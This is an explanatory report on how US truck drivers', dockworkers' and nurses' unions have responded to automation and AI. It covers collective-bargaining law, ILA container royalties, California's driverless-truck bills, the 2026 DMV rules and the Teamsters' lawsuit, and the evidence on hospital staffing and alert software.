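# How US truck drivers', dockworkers' and nurses' unions have confronted AI and automation

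## What US unions can bargain over, and how they met earlier machines

Since 2023, unions representing US truck drivers, nurses and dockworkers have fought over machines that could do part of their members' work. The International Brotherhood of Teamsters, which represents truck drivers and many other workers, sought a California law requiring a trained person in every heavy driverless truck. The California Nurses Association (CNA) and its national union, National Nurses United (NNU), protested in April 2024 against artificial intelligence in patient care. The International Longshoremen's Association (ILA), the union of East and Gulf Coast dockworkers, closed the container ports on those coasts for three days in October 2024.

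American unions usually pursue their aims through collective bargaining, in which they negotiate a binding contract with an employer over pay and working conditions. What a union can achieve this way depends on what share of a trade's workers it represents and what the law requires employers to discuss.

### Who the unions represent

The Teamsters are by far the largest of the three, with about 1.3 million members by their own count, but few of those members work for trucking companies. Unionstats' *Union Membership, Coverage, Density and Employment by Industry*, which compiles survey data, reports that all unions together had 130,000 members in truck transportation in 2023. That was 7.3 percent of the industry's employees, and 8.3 percent worked under a union contract. The figure includes office staff and mechanics but leaves out drivers at parcel companies and in food distributors' own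 fleets, where the Teamsters seem to be stronger.

The Teamsters had organized roughly 90 percent of long-haul trucking by the 1950s, according to Phenomenal World's *The Window of Opportunity in Trucking* (2026). Transport Topics' *The State of the Union* puts the union's share at roughly 60 percent of the nation's truckers just before deregulation in 1980. Until Congress opened the market that year, a federal commission licensed routes and set minimum prices, which favored big carriers with steady, unionized workforces. The number of registered interstate carriers has since grown from fewer than 20,000 to more than 580,000, according to Phenomenal World, and over nine-tenths of them have fewer than ten trucks. Two of the large unionized carriers, Consolidated Freightways and Yellow, went bankrupt in 2002 and 2023. The union still has contracts at ABF Freight, Ryder and others, but its recent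 growth has come from warehouses, solid waste, passenger transport, cannabis and rail, according to the BLET, its affiliate for locomotive engineers.

Nurses are better organized, though most have no union. Unionstats' *Union Membership, Coverage, Density and Employment by Occupation* shows that 17.7 percent of registered nurses were union members in 2024 and 19.7 percent, about 697,000 people, were covered by a union contract. NNU, the country's largest nurses' union, had about 225,000 members in mid-2024, according to Healthcare Brew's *Why nurses are protesting AI*. That would be about a third of nurses with union coverage and about 6 percent of all registered nurses.

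The federal tables have no row for longshore work, so there is no comparable survey figure for the docks, and the contract is better evidence of coverage. In the *Master Contract* between the ILA and the United States Maritime Alliance (USMX), which bargains for ocean carriers and terminal operators, the employers recognize the ILA as sole representative of longshoremen, clerks, checkers and maintenance workers in all ports from Maine to Texas. If a carrier does not sign, the union may refuse to work its ships. This comes close to full coverage within the container trade. The ILA claims more than 85,000 longshoremen, but that includes the Great Lakes, the major rivers, Puerto Rico, eastern Canada and the Bahamas. Labor Notes' *Longshore Deal Secures New Automation Language and Big Pay Bump* put the number in the 2024 strike at 20,000.

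The newest official figures, in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Union Members* (2026), cover broader groups. They leave out the self-employed, including every trucker who owns the truck and works alone.

| Group | Year | Members | Under a union contract | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truck transportation (industry) | 2023 | 7.3% | 8.3% | Unionstats |
| Transportation and material moving jobs | 2025 | 12.8% | 14.1% | Bureau of Labor Statistics |
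| Registered nurses | 2024 | 17.7% | 19.7% | Unionstats |
| Healthcare practitioners and technicians | 2025 | 12.0% | 13.5% | Bureau of Labor Statistics |
| All private-sector employees | 2025 | 5.9% | 6.8% | Bureau of Labor Statistics |

These numbers partly explain the unions' choice of tactics. A contract binds only the employers who sign it. If the Teamsters won a ban on driverless trucks at every company where they still have members, the rest of the industry could buy the trucks anyway and undercut those companies. A state law would bind every company on the state's roads. The ILA doesn't have this problem because its members handle nearly every container on its coasts, so a strike there stops the trade. Coverage is probably not the only reason, since the Teamsters also have allies in the California legislature, but it limits what a strike could achieve.

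### What an employer must discuss

The National Labor Relations Act of 1935, which covers most private employers, requires employers and unions to negotiate in good faith over wages, hours and other terms and conditions of employment. Lawyers call these mandatory subjects of bargaining. Both sides must negotiate over them, but neither has to agree. If talks reach a real deadlock, the employer may put its last offer into effect and the union may strike. An employer can decline to discuss other subjects.

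The Supreme Court has never quite settled whether employers must bargain over the decision to buy a labor-saving machine. In *Fibreboard Paper Products v. NLRB* (1964), a manufacturer had replaced its own maintenance workers with a contractor's, who did the same jobs in the same plant. The Court held that the company should have bargained over the decision itself, because only who did the work and what it cost had changed, and a union could plausibly have offered savings of its own. Justice Potter Stewart agreed with the result but wanted the ruling kept narrow. He wrote that some decisions lie at the core of a business owner's control, and gave investment in labor-saving machinery as an example.

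*First National Maintenance Corp. v. NLRB* (1981) moved the law partway toward Stewart's position. A cleaning company had dropped a nursing home as a customer over a fee dispute and dismissed the staff who worked there. The Court held that the company did not have to bargain over whether to end the contract. It reasoned that, for decisions of this kind, employers should have to bargain only where the benefit to labor relations outweighs the burden on the business. The company did have to bargain over the effects of its decision, such as severance pay, and early enough for the talks to be meaningful. In a footnote, the justices expressly left open whether employers must bargain over automation, which was to be judged on the facts of each case.

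A union that can bargain over a decision may stop a machine or change what the employer buys, while a union with a right only to effects bargaining negotiates retraining, transfers and compensation after the purchase. Unions with enough leverage therefore try to write limits on new technology into the contract, so that the limits don't depend on how a court would classify the decision. The ILA's current agreement bans fully automated terminals and sets a procedure for partial automation.

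Most union contracts contain a no-strike clause, in which the union agrees not to strike while the contract runs and instead accepts arbitration, where an outside person settles a dispute with a decision that binds both sides. In the USMX agreement, the employers give up lockouts in return. The clause lists some exceptions. For instance, the ILA may refuse to work for an employer who defies a final ruling under the grievance procedure. The agreement also gives employees the right not to cross a genuine picket line. In other industries, the right to strike in support of another group's dispute, known as a sympathy strike, depends on the wording of the no-strike clause. Federal law also requires nurses' unions to give ten days' notice before any strike at a healthcare institution.

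A union has the most power over technology when its contract expires. If an employer introduces a machine in the second year of a six-year contract, any dispute over it usually goes to arbitrators. The International Longshoremen's Association struck on October 1, 2024, the day after its contract expired.

### Why a union may hold on to work

Work preservation means contract terms that reserve union members' traditional work for them when technology changes. Such terms can come close to violating federal labor law. The Teamsters had built much of their strength on secondary boycotts, in which a union pressures one company to influence another, and Congress outlawed these in 1947. In 1959 it also banned most contracts in which an employer promises a union not to do business with someone else. A work preservation clause can closely resemble such a promise because it can stop the employer from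 giving the work to another company.

Dockworkers used to load cargo into ships piece by piece. Sealed steel shipping containers let warehouses and trucking firms miles inland pack ("stuff") and unpack ("strip") goods with cheaper labor. The ILA and the carriers responded with the Rules on Containers. These required ILA members to pack or unpack a carrier's container at the pier if anyone other than the cargo's owner would otherwise have done the work within 50 miles of a port. A carrier that broke the rule paid $1,000 per container.

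The National Labor Relations Board, the federal agency that enforces the 1935 act, found the rules unlawful because it believed the union was trying to take work that inland firms already did. In *NLRB v. International Longshoremen's Association* (1980), the Supreme Court held that the Board should have looked first at what longshoremen had traditionally done, and then asked whether the rules were meant to preserve that work or to pursue some aim elsewhere. The employer must also have the power to assign the work. When the case returned in 1985, the Board had accepted most of the rules but still objected to some, arguing that containers had eliminated part of the old pier work, leaving nothing of that part to preserve. The Court rejected this too. It held that a union does not lose its claim because a new method has made the old task unnecessary, and that whether the rules were an efficient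 response to the container was irrelevant.

That precedent is about as favorable as a union facing automation could hope for, but it protects only terms an employer agrees to sign. The Federal Maritime Commission still struck down the 50-mile rules in 1987, ruling that they violated shipping law by discriminating against some shippers, and an appeals court agreed the next year. A shorter set of rules survives in an appendix to the USMX agreement, including a ban on trucking containers out in batches to avoid ILA labor.

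### Two bargains of 1960

Dockworkers on the two coasts reached agreements over container shipping in the same year but on different terms. In the West, the International Longshoremen's and Warehousemen's Union, a separate union led by Harry Bridges, signed the Mechanization and Modernization Agreement with the Pacific Maritime Association. Over 25 years, its members had built up rules that limited the weight of a sling load, fixed the size of work gangs and required them to handle some cargo twice. The union gave up most of these rules and let employers introduce any machines they wanted, as long as the work stayed safe and longshoremen were not made to work faster. In return, employers paid about $5 million a year, or about $29 million over the life of the agreement, to fund early retirement and guaranteed weekly pay. They also promised not to lay off fully registered longshoremen.

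Bridges thought the machines would come whatever the union did, so it should sell its consent while employers would still pay for it. The payment went to the men then on the registered list, and those who came later worked without the rules. Automation has since gone furthest on the West Coast. Labor Notes reports that the only fully autonomous cranes in US ports are there, under an agreement with the same union, and that autonomous trucks and cranes entirely replace human operators at one Long Beach terminal.

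The ILA instead obtained a tax on containers. In December 1959 it and the New York employers agreed that carriers would pay one, and they left the amount to a three-man arbitration board. The board's award of November 16, 1960, which the USMX agreement still reprints, covered containers loaded or unloaded away from the pier by non-ILA labor. It set the rate at 35 cents a ton on conventional ships, 70 cents on partly converted ones and $1 on ships mainly fitted for containers, backdated to July 1. The union's man on the board dissented from the rates, and F. M. McCarthy dissented from the backdating. From October 1961 either side could ask for a new rate. The union would have to show that containers had eliminated substantially more jobs, and the employers would have to show that they had not.

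The $1 rate is still in force, 66 years of inflation later. The parties have added to it: a second royalty in 1971, a third in 1977, and a fourth that has stood at $1.50 since 2018. Suppose a full container ship lands a box holding ten tons of cargo that no ILA member packed or will unpack. Under Articles XII and XIII of the USMX agreement the carrier owes:

- First and third royalties, $1 a ton each: $20, for supplemental wages.
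- Second royalty at $1 and fourth at $1.50: $25, for the dockworkers' health plan.

Smaller assessments of 85 cents a ton for local benefit funds and 25 cents a ton for container packing stations and training bring the bill to $56. The royalties would not apply if ILA members had packed the box. To allow for competition, the contract lowers the whole charge to 55 cents a ton, or $5.50 for the same box, on cargo to or from the Caribbean Basin through Florida and Gulf ports.

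The wage money goes into a fund for each port, which pays it out to eligible workers, so a busy port with few dockworkers pays each of them more. Employers had come to keep half of the royalties above a tonnage limit, but the 2024–2030 contract ended that. Labor Notes expected the change to be worth tens of thousands of dollars a year to each worker at the busier ports. The union also gains, because it collects dues of 10 percent on royalties and 0.9 percent on ordinary pay. The arrangement has lasted well as a way of sharing a machine's profits, but it does little to keep jobs, because a carrier that pays the royalty can have the box packed anywhere.

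### Jobs now, or survival later

Some people who worry about AI think disputes like these are not the main concern. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of human extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Its signatories included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Two months earlier the researchers Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell had argued nearly the reverse. Responding to a Future of Life Institute open letter that called for a pause in training the most powerful systems, they argued that talk of hypothetical future minds draws attention away from what companies do with AI now, including the exploitation of workers. The two concerns need not compete as much as this suggests,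 and the pause letter also raised the question of whether we should automate away all the jobs. The nurses' complaint is about the present. Michelle Mahon of NNU told Healthcare Brew that the most harmful thing the union saw was the use of AI to redesign care and "usurp the skill of decision-makers".

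## Driverless trucks in California, from the 2023 veto to the 2026 lawsuit

Because the Teamsters represent only a small share of truck drivers, they have fought driverless trucks mainly by seeking a state law that would apply to every company. The California legislature passed one in 2023 and another in 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed both. In April 2026 the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) allowed driverless trucks on the roads, and in August the union sued.

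An autonomous truck is usually an ordinary tractor unit fitted with cameras, radar, laser sensors and a computer that steers and brakes. Developers have concentrated on highway routes between depots near the freeway. These routes have no pedestrians and few intersections. Staff in a remote office can help a truck that gets stuck.

### What AB 316 would have required

Assembly Bill 316 covered autonomous vehicles with a gross weight of 10,001 pounds or more, from large delivery vans to 80,000-pound semis. It did not cover driver aids such as lane keeping and automatic braking. Under the text in CalMatters' *AB 316* (2023), the bill would have barred these vehicles from testing or carrying goods or passengers on public roads without a human safety operator inside. The operator would have needed training in driving the vehicle and shutting it off, and all the qualifications state and federal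 law require for that type of vehicle. For a semi that means a commercial license, so the job would have gone to a trucker and the company would have saved little on wages.

Manufacturers testing heavy vehicles would have had 10 days to report any collision that caused injury, death or property damage. Each year they would also have had to explain every disengagement, meaning any time the self-driving system failed or the test driver had to take over for safety.

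The requirement had no expiry date. The DMV was to report to the legislature on safety and jobs by January 1, 2029, or five years after testing began, whichever came later, and to recommend keeping, changing or dropping the human operator. Legislators intended to hold a hearing on the report. The DMV could not let companies deploy heavy vehicles without an operator until at least a year after that hearing, and then only if the legislature and governor expressly agreed. The ban could not have ended before 2030, although Transport Topics' *Newsom Vetoes Bill Requiring Human in Autonomous Trucks* described the bill as a five-year ban. The DMV also needed the legislature to fund the report, so lawmakers could have prolonged the ban by not funding it.

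The Assembly passed the bill 69 to 4 in May 2023 and the Senate passed it 36 to 2 in September.

California did not allow autonomous trucks of this weight at the time, even with a driver at the wheel. According to the Assembly Transportation Committee, the DMV had originally excluded them because a heavier vehicle does much more damage in a collision. In January 2023, after years of lobbying by the industry, the department held a workshop on lifting the exclusion. AB 316 was meant to become law before that happened. When Newsom vetoed it, the old ban stayed in force, and companies could not legally test heavy autonomous trucks in California for another two and a half years.

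### The arguments and the veto

The Teamsters sponsored the bill and highway safety groups backed it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom kills driverless truck safety bill, says he trusts the DMV* (2023). Supporters argued that the trucks were dangerous and would put drivers out of work. Lorena Gonzalez Fletcher, head of the California Labor Federation, told Fortune (2023) that removing drivers would eliminate a quarter of a million jobs in the state.

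Driverless technology companies, Silicon Valley lobbyists and chambers of commerce opposed the bill. According to NewsNation's *FAQ*, the governor's own Office of Business and Economic Development warned that it would push developers out of California. The state's existing ban had already largely done so, since companies were testing their heavy trucks in Texas, Arizona and Arkansas.

Newsom vetoed the bill on September 22, 2023. In the *AB 316 Veto Message* (2023), he called it "unnecessary" because a 2012 law already let the DMV regulate autonomous vehicles and suspend or revoke permits. He wrote that the department was drafting rules for heavy vehicles and would consult the highway patrol, federal regulators and the public. He also told the state's labor agency to lead talks the following year on how to reduce the effect on employment. He argued in the message that the DMV should decide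 when driverless trucks were safe, without claiming that they already were.

The DMV later used its powers against Cruise, a robotaxi company, which lost both its deployment permit and its permit to test without a driver. But the DMV answers to the governor, and the Teamsters had far more support in the legislature. Both chambers had passed AB 316 by more than the two-thirds needed to override a veto, but they did not try to override it. According to FreightWaves' *Governor vetoes autonomous trucking ban in California*, the legislature had not overridden any governor since 1979.

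The next year's bill, AB 2286, would again have required a human safety operator in vehicles above the same weight, along with a DMV report on safety and jobs. The legislature passed it in late August 2024. A day later the DMV released draft rules that would allow driverless trucks, and Teamsters president Sean O'Brien accused Newsom of welcoming them "with open arms", Heavy Duty Trucking reported. Newsom vetoed AB 2286 too, as the California Air Resources Board's *Assembly Bill 2286 (Aguiar-Curry, Cecilia), Autonomous Vehicles (Vetoed)* (2024) records.

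In 2025 the union backed a narrower bill, AB 33, which would have required a trained person in any autonomous vehicle delivering commercial goods to a home or business, according to LAist. The bill cleared the Assembly's transportation committee that spring, but the DMV went ahead with its rules, formally proposing them in April 2025, revising them twice and winning final approval on April 28, 2026. The Teamsters were still citing polls in favor of a human-operator law that August.

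### What the 2026 rules allow

A company must now earn three permits in order. The California DMV proposed the mileage requirements below in its *Notice of Proposed Action* (2025) and kept them in the final text of *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*.

| Permit | Person in the cab | Autonomous miles needed for the next permit |
|---|---|---|
| Testing with a driver | Safety driver | 500,000, including 100,000 in California |
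| Driverless testing | None required | Another 500,000, including 100,000 in California |
| Commercial deployment | None required | – |

Most of the miles can come from other states if the company hands over its records, so the California minimum is fairly easy to reach. Five trucks averaging 400 miles a day would cover the first 100,000 miles in 50 days. Companies may also charge for hauling freight during testing, so a truck could compete with human drivers before it has a deployment permit.

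Each application must include a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is safe enough for its intended roads and conditions. Before a truck can be deployed commercially, the DMV must be satisfied that it poses no "unreasonable risk". The rules don't define that phrase, as the law firm Covington pointed out in *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026). The department can limit a company's fleet size, speed or operating area after an incident.

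The rules exclude household movers, oversize loads, bulk liquids and placarded hazardous materials. Driverless trucks must also stay off local roads with speed limits of 25 miles per hour or less, unless the road is on a direct route between depots, warehouses or similar sites. The DMV at first wanted a list of every route but dropped the idea after companies called it burdensome.

It also abolished disengagement reports, which AB 316 would have written into law. The DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* (2026) explained that these reports counted routine and precautionary takeovers and gave little insight into safety. Companies must now report system failures that prevent a vehicle from driving reliably. A cautious test driver could indeed make a good system look bad in the old reports, but the new ones depend more on the company's judgment of what counts as a failure.

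Kodiak received its permit on August 13, 2026, according to CCJ's *Kodiak gets autonomous permit for California testing*, and Aurora was the other company in the first group. For now, both must keep a safety driver behind the wheel, much as AB 316 would have required. Popa (2026) reported in *California's first self-driving trucks are already testing* that Kodiak had a handful of trucks running by mid-August, mostly around its office in Mountain View.

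### The lawsuit

Teamsters California, the union's state organization, filed suit in Alameda County Superior Court on August 5, eight days before Kodiak got its permit. The suit mainly challenges how the DMV adopted its rules. California agencies must study and publish the economic effects of any major regulation, meaning one with at least $50 million in costs or benefits in its first year. The DMV treated its rules as minor and skipped the study, which Teamsters California (2026) argues broke the law and denied the public a meaningful say. The union also claims that the DMV failed to consider the danger that trucks still in testing pose to other motorists.

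The complaint, which Riquelmy quotes in *Union sues California over plans to fast-track autonomous trucks*, contrasts the DMV's estimate of $5.8 million with the union's own figure of almost $288 million in direct first-year costs, or almost $576 million with indirect ones. The DMV's estimate, from its 2025 notice, covers manufacturers' cost of complying with data reporting requirements, while the union's also includes what companies would spend on buildings, trucks, test drivers and technicians to enter the state.

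The DMV's own documents help the union here. Its *Initial Statement of Reasons* (2025) predicted a positive economic impact "as more manufacturers enter the state", but gave no dollar value. The department also wrote that the rules might create jobs. None of the eight documents it listed as having relied on was about employment, and most were about hard braking and industry standards. Newsom had promised in 2023 that the labor agency would examine the effect on employment.

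To reach $50 million, the union has to show that autonomous trucking will quickly bring a lot of money into California, which the industry also argues in favor of the technology. The union doesn't have to show that drivers will soon lose work, and few could in the first year, when the trucks still carry drivers.

The Teamsters want the court to cancel the rules, stop the DMV from enforcing them and declare them major regulations. Filing the suit did not suspend the rules. The DMV and the state's finance department, both defendants, declined to comment to Riquelmy. The union may also get a reversal from the next governor. Newsom's term ends in January 2027, and Xavier Becerra promised during the campaign to reverse the heavy-truck rules if elected.

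The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, conceded that the DMV "made a mistake and needs to deliver its study". But it called the suit an opportunistic attempt to block innovation, because the union wants the rules repealed and, in R Street's account, does not ask for the missing study (R Street Institute, 2026). It also accused the Teamsters of using safety to disguise a case about jobs, and argued that a repeal would only send the industry to the more than 30 other states that allow the trucks.

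Julie Gutman Dickinson, a lawyer for the union, defended repeal in Engadget's *The California Teamsters union is suing the state over self-driving trucks*, saying that rescinding the rules was the only way to protect the public's right to scrutinize them. R Street also seems to be wrong about the study, because a ruling that the rules are major would require the DMV to complete a study before adopting them again. The union has been open about its interest in jobs. In announcing the suit, it called the trucks "an existential threat" to its members' livelihoods.

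R Street is more convincing about the union's aims. The Teamsters wanted a human in every cab long before the DMV skipped a study, and a thorough study probably wouldn't change their minds. R Street's comparison with the early Teamsters, who drove horse-drawn wagons and retrained to drive motor vehicles, is weak because a motor truck still needed a driver.

### How many jobs are at risk

Reports on the lawsuit put the number of threatened jobs at either 200,000 or 400,000. The lower figure comes from the complaint, according to which the trucks could in time eliminate the jobs of over 200,000 semi drivers on company payrolls in California. Engadget reached 400,000 by adding a similar number of self-employed drivers.

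The Bureau of Labor Statistics also counts roughly 200,000 heavy and tractor-trailer drivers on California payrolls. The complaint's figure is therefore the size of the whole occupation, and it would be a forecast only if driverless trucks could eventually do all of the work. The second 200,000 is harder to support. In 2022, when a court order shielding trucking from California's stricter law on independent contractors ended, the industry usually put the number of owner-operators in the state at about 70,000. That would make about 270,000 drivers in total, close to the Labor Federation's quarter of a million. A broader definition of self-employed drivers might explain the complaint's higher number.

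The sociologist and former trucker Steve Viscelli estimated in *Driverless?* (2018) that about 294,000 long-distance drivers nationwide were most at risk from automation. That was about one in six of the country's heavy-truck drivers at the time. If California had the same share, a little over 30,000 of its employed drivers would be most at risk. In the scenario Viscelli thought likely, autonomous trucks would take over highway driving while people handled local streets, loading docks and specialized freight. He expected some new local jobs, often worse paid than the ones they replaced.

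The calculation is rough, and California's mix of port, farm and long-distance freight may differ from the country's. Viscelli was also describing 2018 technology. Trucks that can handle city streets would threaten more jobs, and the California rules don't confine them to highways. But someone would still have to secure loads and handle breakdowns, and the rules reserve some kinds of freight for human drivers. For the first wave, tens of thousands of jobs seems a more reasonable estimate than 200,000. The DMV's prediction of job creation, which includes no figure for jobs lost, seems less reasonable than either estimate.

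### What the Texas record can show

Driverless trucking is further along in Texas than in California. Aurora began hauling freight between Dallas and Houston without a driver in spring 2025. Within weeks it put an observer back in the driver's seat at the truck manufacturer's request, though it said its system still did all the driving. By January 2026 the company had reported 250,000 driverless miles and no collisions that it blamed on its system. It has completed a 1,000-mile driverless run, which the Teamsters cite in their complaint as a sign of how soon the trucks could spread in California.

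The record is encouraging, but it can't yet show whether the trucks have fewer fatal crashes per mile than human drivers. In the United States, large trucks are involved in roughly one fatal crash for every 60 million miles. At that rate, human drivers would have a more than 99 percent chance of covering 250,000 miles without a fatal crash, and about a 98 percent chance of covering the million miles that California requires without one.

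Under a standard rule of thumb, if a fleet drives *N* miles without a fatal crash, we can be 95 percent confident that its true fatal crash rate is below 3 per *N* miles. To show that its rate is no worse than one per 60 million miles, it would have to drive about 180 million miles without a fatal crash. Any fatal crash along the way would increase the distance needed.

Minor collisions are much more common, so they can reveal a problem sooner. But for a fair comparison, researchers would need to include human drivers on the same highways in similar weather and count crashes no matter whom the company blames. The union's evidence is also limited, because its leaders point to problems with Waymo's robotaxis, and a car on city streets is a poor guide to how a loaded semi behaves on a freeway.

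These numbers do not settle whether California should allow the trucks. Regulators cannot get 180 million miles of evidence if the trucks are kept off the road, which is an argument for testing in stages. The numbers are also a reason to keep a person in the cab while the evidence builds up, as the Teamsters want. The disagreement is over when that person can leave. AB 316 would have left the decision to elected politicians after a report on safety and jobs, while the current rules leave it to the DMV after a fixed number of miles and a review of the company's safety case.

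### Federal law and the UPS contract

Congress could override a California law requiring a human operator in the cab, however large the majority that passed it. AB 316 acknowledged that federal vehicle safety regulations would prevail over conflicting state ones. R Street wants a federal framework to replace the states' differing rules and favors the SELF DRIVE Act, a House bill from Republican Bob Latta and Democrat Debbie Dingell that would set national safety standards for autonomous vehicles, including heavy trucks for the first time.

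The Teamsters can also bargain with the companies that still employ their members. Their 2023 contract with UPS, which covers about 340,000 workers, requires the company to notify the union of planned technological changes. If new technology creates work that replaces or modifies what members do, UPS must give them that work and any training it requires. With driverless trucks, members could claim jobs such as inspecting vehicles at the depot or monitoring them remotely. But one person may be able to monitor several trucks, so the union could keep the work under this clause and still lose jobs.

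## Nurses and AI in hospitals, from the 2024 protest to the 2026 contract fights

AI reached hospital wards largely through the electronic records nurses use to chart their work. Software now estimates how many nurses the next shift needs, warns when a patient may be getting worse and helps plan discharges. No single tool does a nurse's whole job, whereas a driverless truck might do all of a driver's. The nurses' unions object that hospitals use the software to justify staffing fewer nurses and to override nurses' judgment. These unions represent a far larger share of nurses than the Teamsters do of truck drivers, so they have been able to seek limits in contracts as well as in law.

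### The protest at Kaiser

On April 22, 2024, the California Nurses Association rallied outside Kaiser Permanente's San Francisco hospital. KQED's *Nurses Warn Patient Safety at Risk as AI Use Spreads* (2024) put the crowd at about 200. Kaiser, a combined health insurer and hospital system, employed about 24,000 of the union's members. That day it was opening an international conference where it presented its use of AI.

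Michelle Gutierrez Vo, a president of the union, told KQED that hospital companies should test new technology and meet with nurses before deploying it. She went further in the union's announcement of the protest, National Nurses United's *California Nurses Association demand patient safeguards against artificial intelligence technology* (2024), demanding that workers and unions take part in every step of development and be "empowered to decide whether and how AI is deployed". An employer could meet the first demand by consulting nurses and then buying the software anyway, whereas the second would give nurses something close to a veto.

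Kaiser replied that it made sure its AI tools were correct and unbiased, and that AI did not replace human assessment. Nearly 100 nurses gathered in Nashville five days later, partly over AI at the hospital chain HCA, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Nurses call for pause on healthcare AI*. In May, NNU called for an immediate pause on new AI in healthcare.

### How late charting can leave a shift short

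California requires hospitals to have a minimum number of nurses, such as one for every five patients on a general medical or surgical ward, and more when patients need more care. Hospitals use acuity scores, which rate how much nursing each patient needs, to work out how many more. Software can affect how many nurses a California hospital schedules above the legal minimum, but it can't lower that minimum.

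Kaiser Permanente chose software from Epic, a big supplier of electronic health records, to replace a scoring system from the 1980s. In *KP-CNA Bargaining Update #15*, from an earlier round of contract talks, Kaiser argued that the new scores accurately reflected the care nurses provided because they came directly from the clinical record. It offered to include nurses in discussions of the rollout and training, which is closer to bargaining over the software's effects than over the decision to buy it.

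The union's complaint is that the record is often incomplete when the software reads it. Lucia Hwang edits NNU's magazine, and Hwang (2024), in *Risky Business*, reported that the systems analyze nurses' charting every four to five hours to predict staffing for the next shift. A made-up ward of 25 patients shows how this could go wrong:

1. The patients will need 72 hours of nursing over the next 12-hour shift, which would take six nurses.
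2. The nurses on duty are too busy to chart everything before the software runs, so 12 hours of that need are missing from the record.
3. The software counts 60 hours, and the hospital schedules five nurses, the legal minimum.
4. Each of the five now has 14.4 hours of work to do in 12 hours. They fall behind on charting too, and the next estimate is also too low.

Cathy Kennedy, another president of the California union, called this a vicious cycle. The cycle should break if nurses catch up on their charting before the next calculation, or if a manager can add a nurse when the score looks wrong. The danger is greatest on wards that are always behind on charting and whose managers treat the score as final.

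Some work may not count even when nurses chart it on time. A Kaiser nurse told Hwang that she teaches patients throughout their stay, but Epic counts this work only once a discharge is under way. Another said the hours spent preparing and double-checking a child's chemotherapy before the child arrives don't count at all. At Keck Medicine of USC, a Los Angeles hospital system, an intensive care nurse said her unit could get six to eight admissions in a shift, while managers staffed for the patients already there.

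Nurses also object to Qventus, a program that automates discharge planning to shorten hospital stays. They worry that a predicted discharge date becomes a target. Kaiser's Desktop Medicine program uses AI to sort messages from patients. Kaiser says it helps regional staff resolve about a third of them before they reach a doctor. Nurses who work with the program told Hwang that the diverted messages go first to a medical assistant, who decides whether a nurse should see them. Heather Aguirre, a Kaiser nurse in Napa, objected that medical assistants are not trained to judge which patients need attention. Her complaint is as much about who reads the sorted messages as about the software, and Kaiser could fix it by having nurses read them instead.

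### What the union's survey can show

National Nurses United surveyed its members between January 18 and March 4, 2024, and received more than 2,300 responses. Several of the survey's percentages apply only to nurses whose employers used a particular tool.

| Answer | Share | Of which nurses |
|---|---|---|
| Did not trust their employer to put patient safety first when introducing AI | 60% | All respondents |
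| Employer uses software to score acuity | 50% | All respondents |
| Computed acuity did not match their own assessment | 69% | Those whose employer uses such software |
| Automated handoff report did not match their own assessment | 48% | Those whose employer uses such reports |
| Could not change scores predicting outcomes, complications or discharge | 40% | Those at facilities with such scores |
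| Could not change assessments made from images or sound | 29% | Those at facilities with such devices |

A handoff is the report a nurse gives to whoever takes over the patient. Jeff Breslin, a Michigan nurse and NNU vice president, said he had seen automated handoffs leave out that a patient had Covid-19 or a badly weakened immune system.

The union did not publish how it recruited the respondents, who made up about 1 percent of its membership, or how many members it asked. A random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about two percentage points, but that margin does not apply if nurses angry about AI were more likely to answer. The respondents also all belonged to a union that was campaigning on AI.

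Still, nearly 800 nurses said the software's acuity scores didn't match their own judgment, which is too many for a few bad installations to explain. The survey can't show what share of American nurses would agree, whether patients were harmed, or how often the scores rather than the nurses were wrong. McKinsey, a consultancy that advises hospitals, surveyed more than 500 US nurses for *Ushering in the next era of frontline nursing with AI* and found a strong belief in AI's potential. Nurses could hold both views, since McKinsey's finding is about what AI might do, while most of NNU's questions were about tools already in use.

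### The clinical evidence

The best evidence for Kaiser's position concerns its Advance Alert Monitor, which runs in 21 of its Northern California hospitals. Every hour, the system estimates the risk that a patient outside intensive care will deteriorate within 12 hours. If the risk is high enough, a nurse at a remote center reviews the case and contacts a rapid-response nurse at the hospital.

In a 2020 study in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, Gabriel Escobar and colleagues examined the introduction of Kaiser's alert system at 19 hospitals. The hospitals started using the system at different times, so the researchers could compare patients who triggered an alert with patients who would have triggered one at hospitals not yet using it. About 16 percent of the first group died within 30 days, compared with 20 percent of the second. After adjusting for differences between the patients,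 the researchers found a 16 percent lower risk of death in the first group. Kaiser's claim that the system saves about 500 lives a year is in line with their estimate. The hospitals were not randomly assigned, so other improvements made at the same time might explain part of the difference.

Nurses say the system raises false alarms and misses patients who are getting worse. E.C. Mitchell, an intensive care nurse at Kaiser's Modesto hospital, told Hwang that following up on false alerts could take close to an hour. These complaints are consistent with the study, because a system can save lives overall and still waste a lot of nurses' time. The study tested the software together with the nurses who screened and responded to its alerts, so it doesn't support using such a system with fewer nurses.

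Epic's alert for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, did much worse in an outside test. Andrew Wong and colleagues ran it on the records of 38,455 hospitalizations at the University of Michigan and published the results in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in 2021. The alert missed 67 percent of the 2,552 sepsis cases. It also went off in 18 percent of all hospitalizations, and only about one in eight of those patients had sepsis. Melissa Beebe, a cancer nurse at UC Davis, also described missed cases and false alarms to Hwang. Epic has since released a new version that hospitals can adjust to their own patients, so the 67 percent figure applies to an older version.

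A 2025 trial in *Nature Medicine* is stronger evidence than either of these studies because it was randomized. Sarah Rossetti and colleagues assigned 74 hospital units in two health systems to either an early-warning system called CONCERN or usual care, and followed more than 60,000 hospital stays. Patients in the CONCERN units had shorter stays and about a 36 percent lower risk of death at any given time. They were also about 25 percent more likely to have an unplanned transfer to intensive care, possibly because staff noticed trouble sooner.

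CONCERN detects when nurses are worried about a patient. Worried nurses tend to check vital signs more often and write more comments, and the software looks for these patterns in their charting. The trial is awkward for both sides. The pause on all new AI that NNU called for would have delayed a tool that probably saves lives. A hospital that left its nurses too little time to check on patients and chart would weaken the signal the tool depends on.

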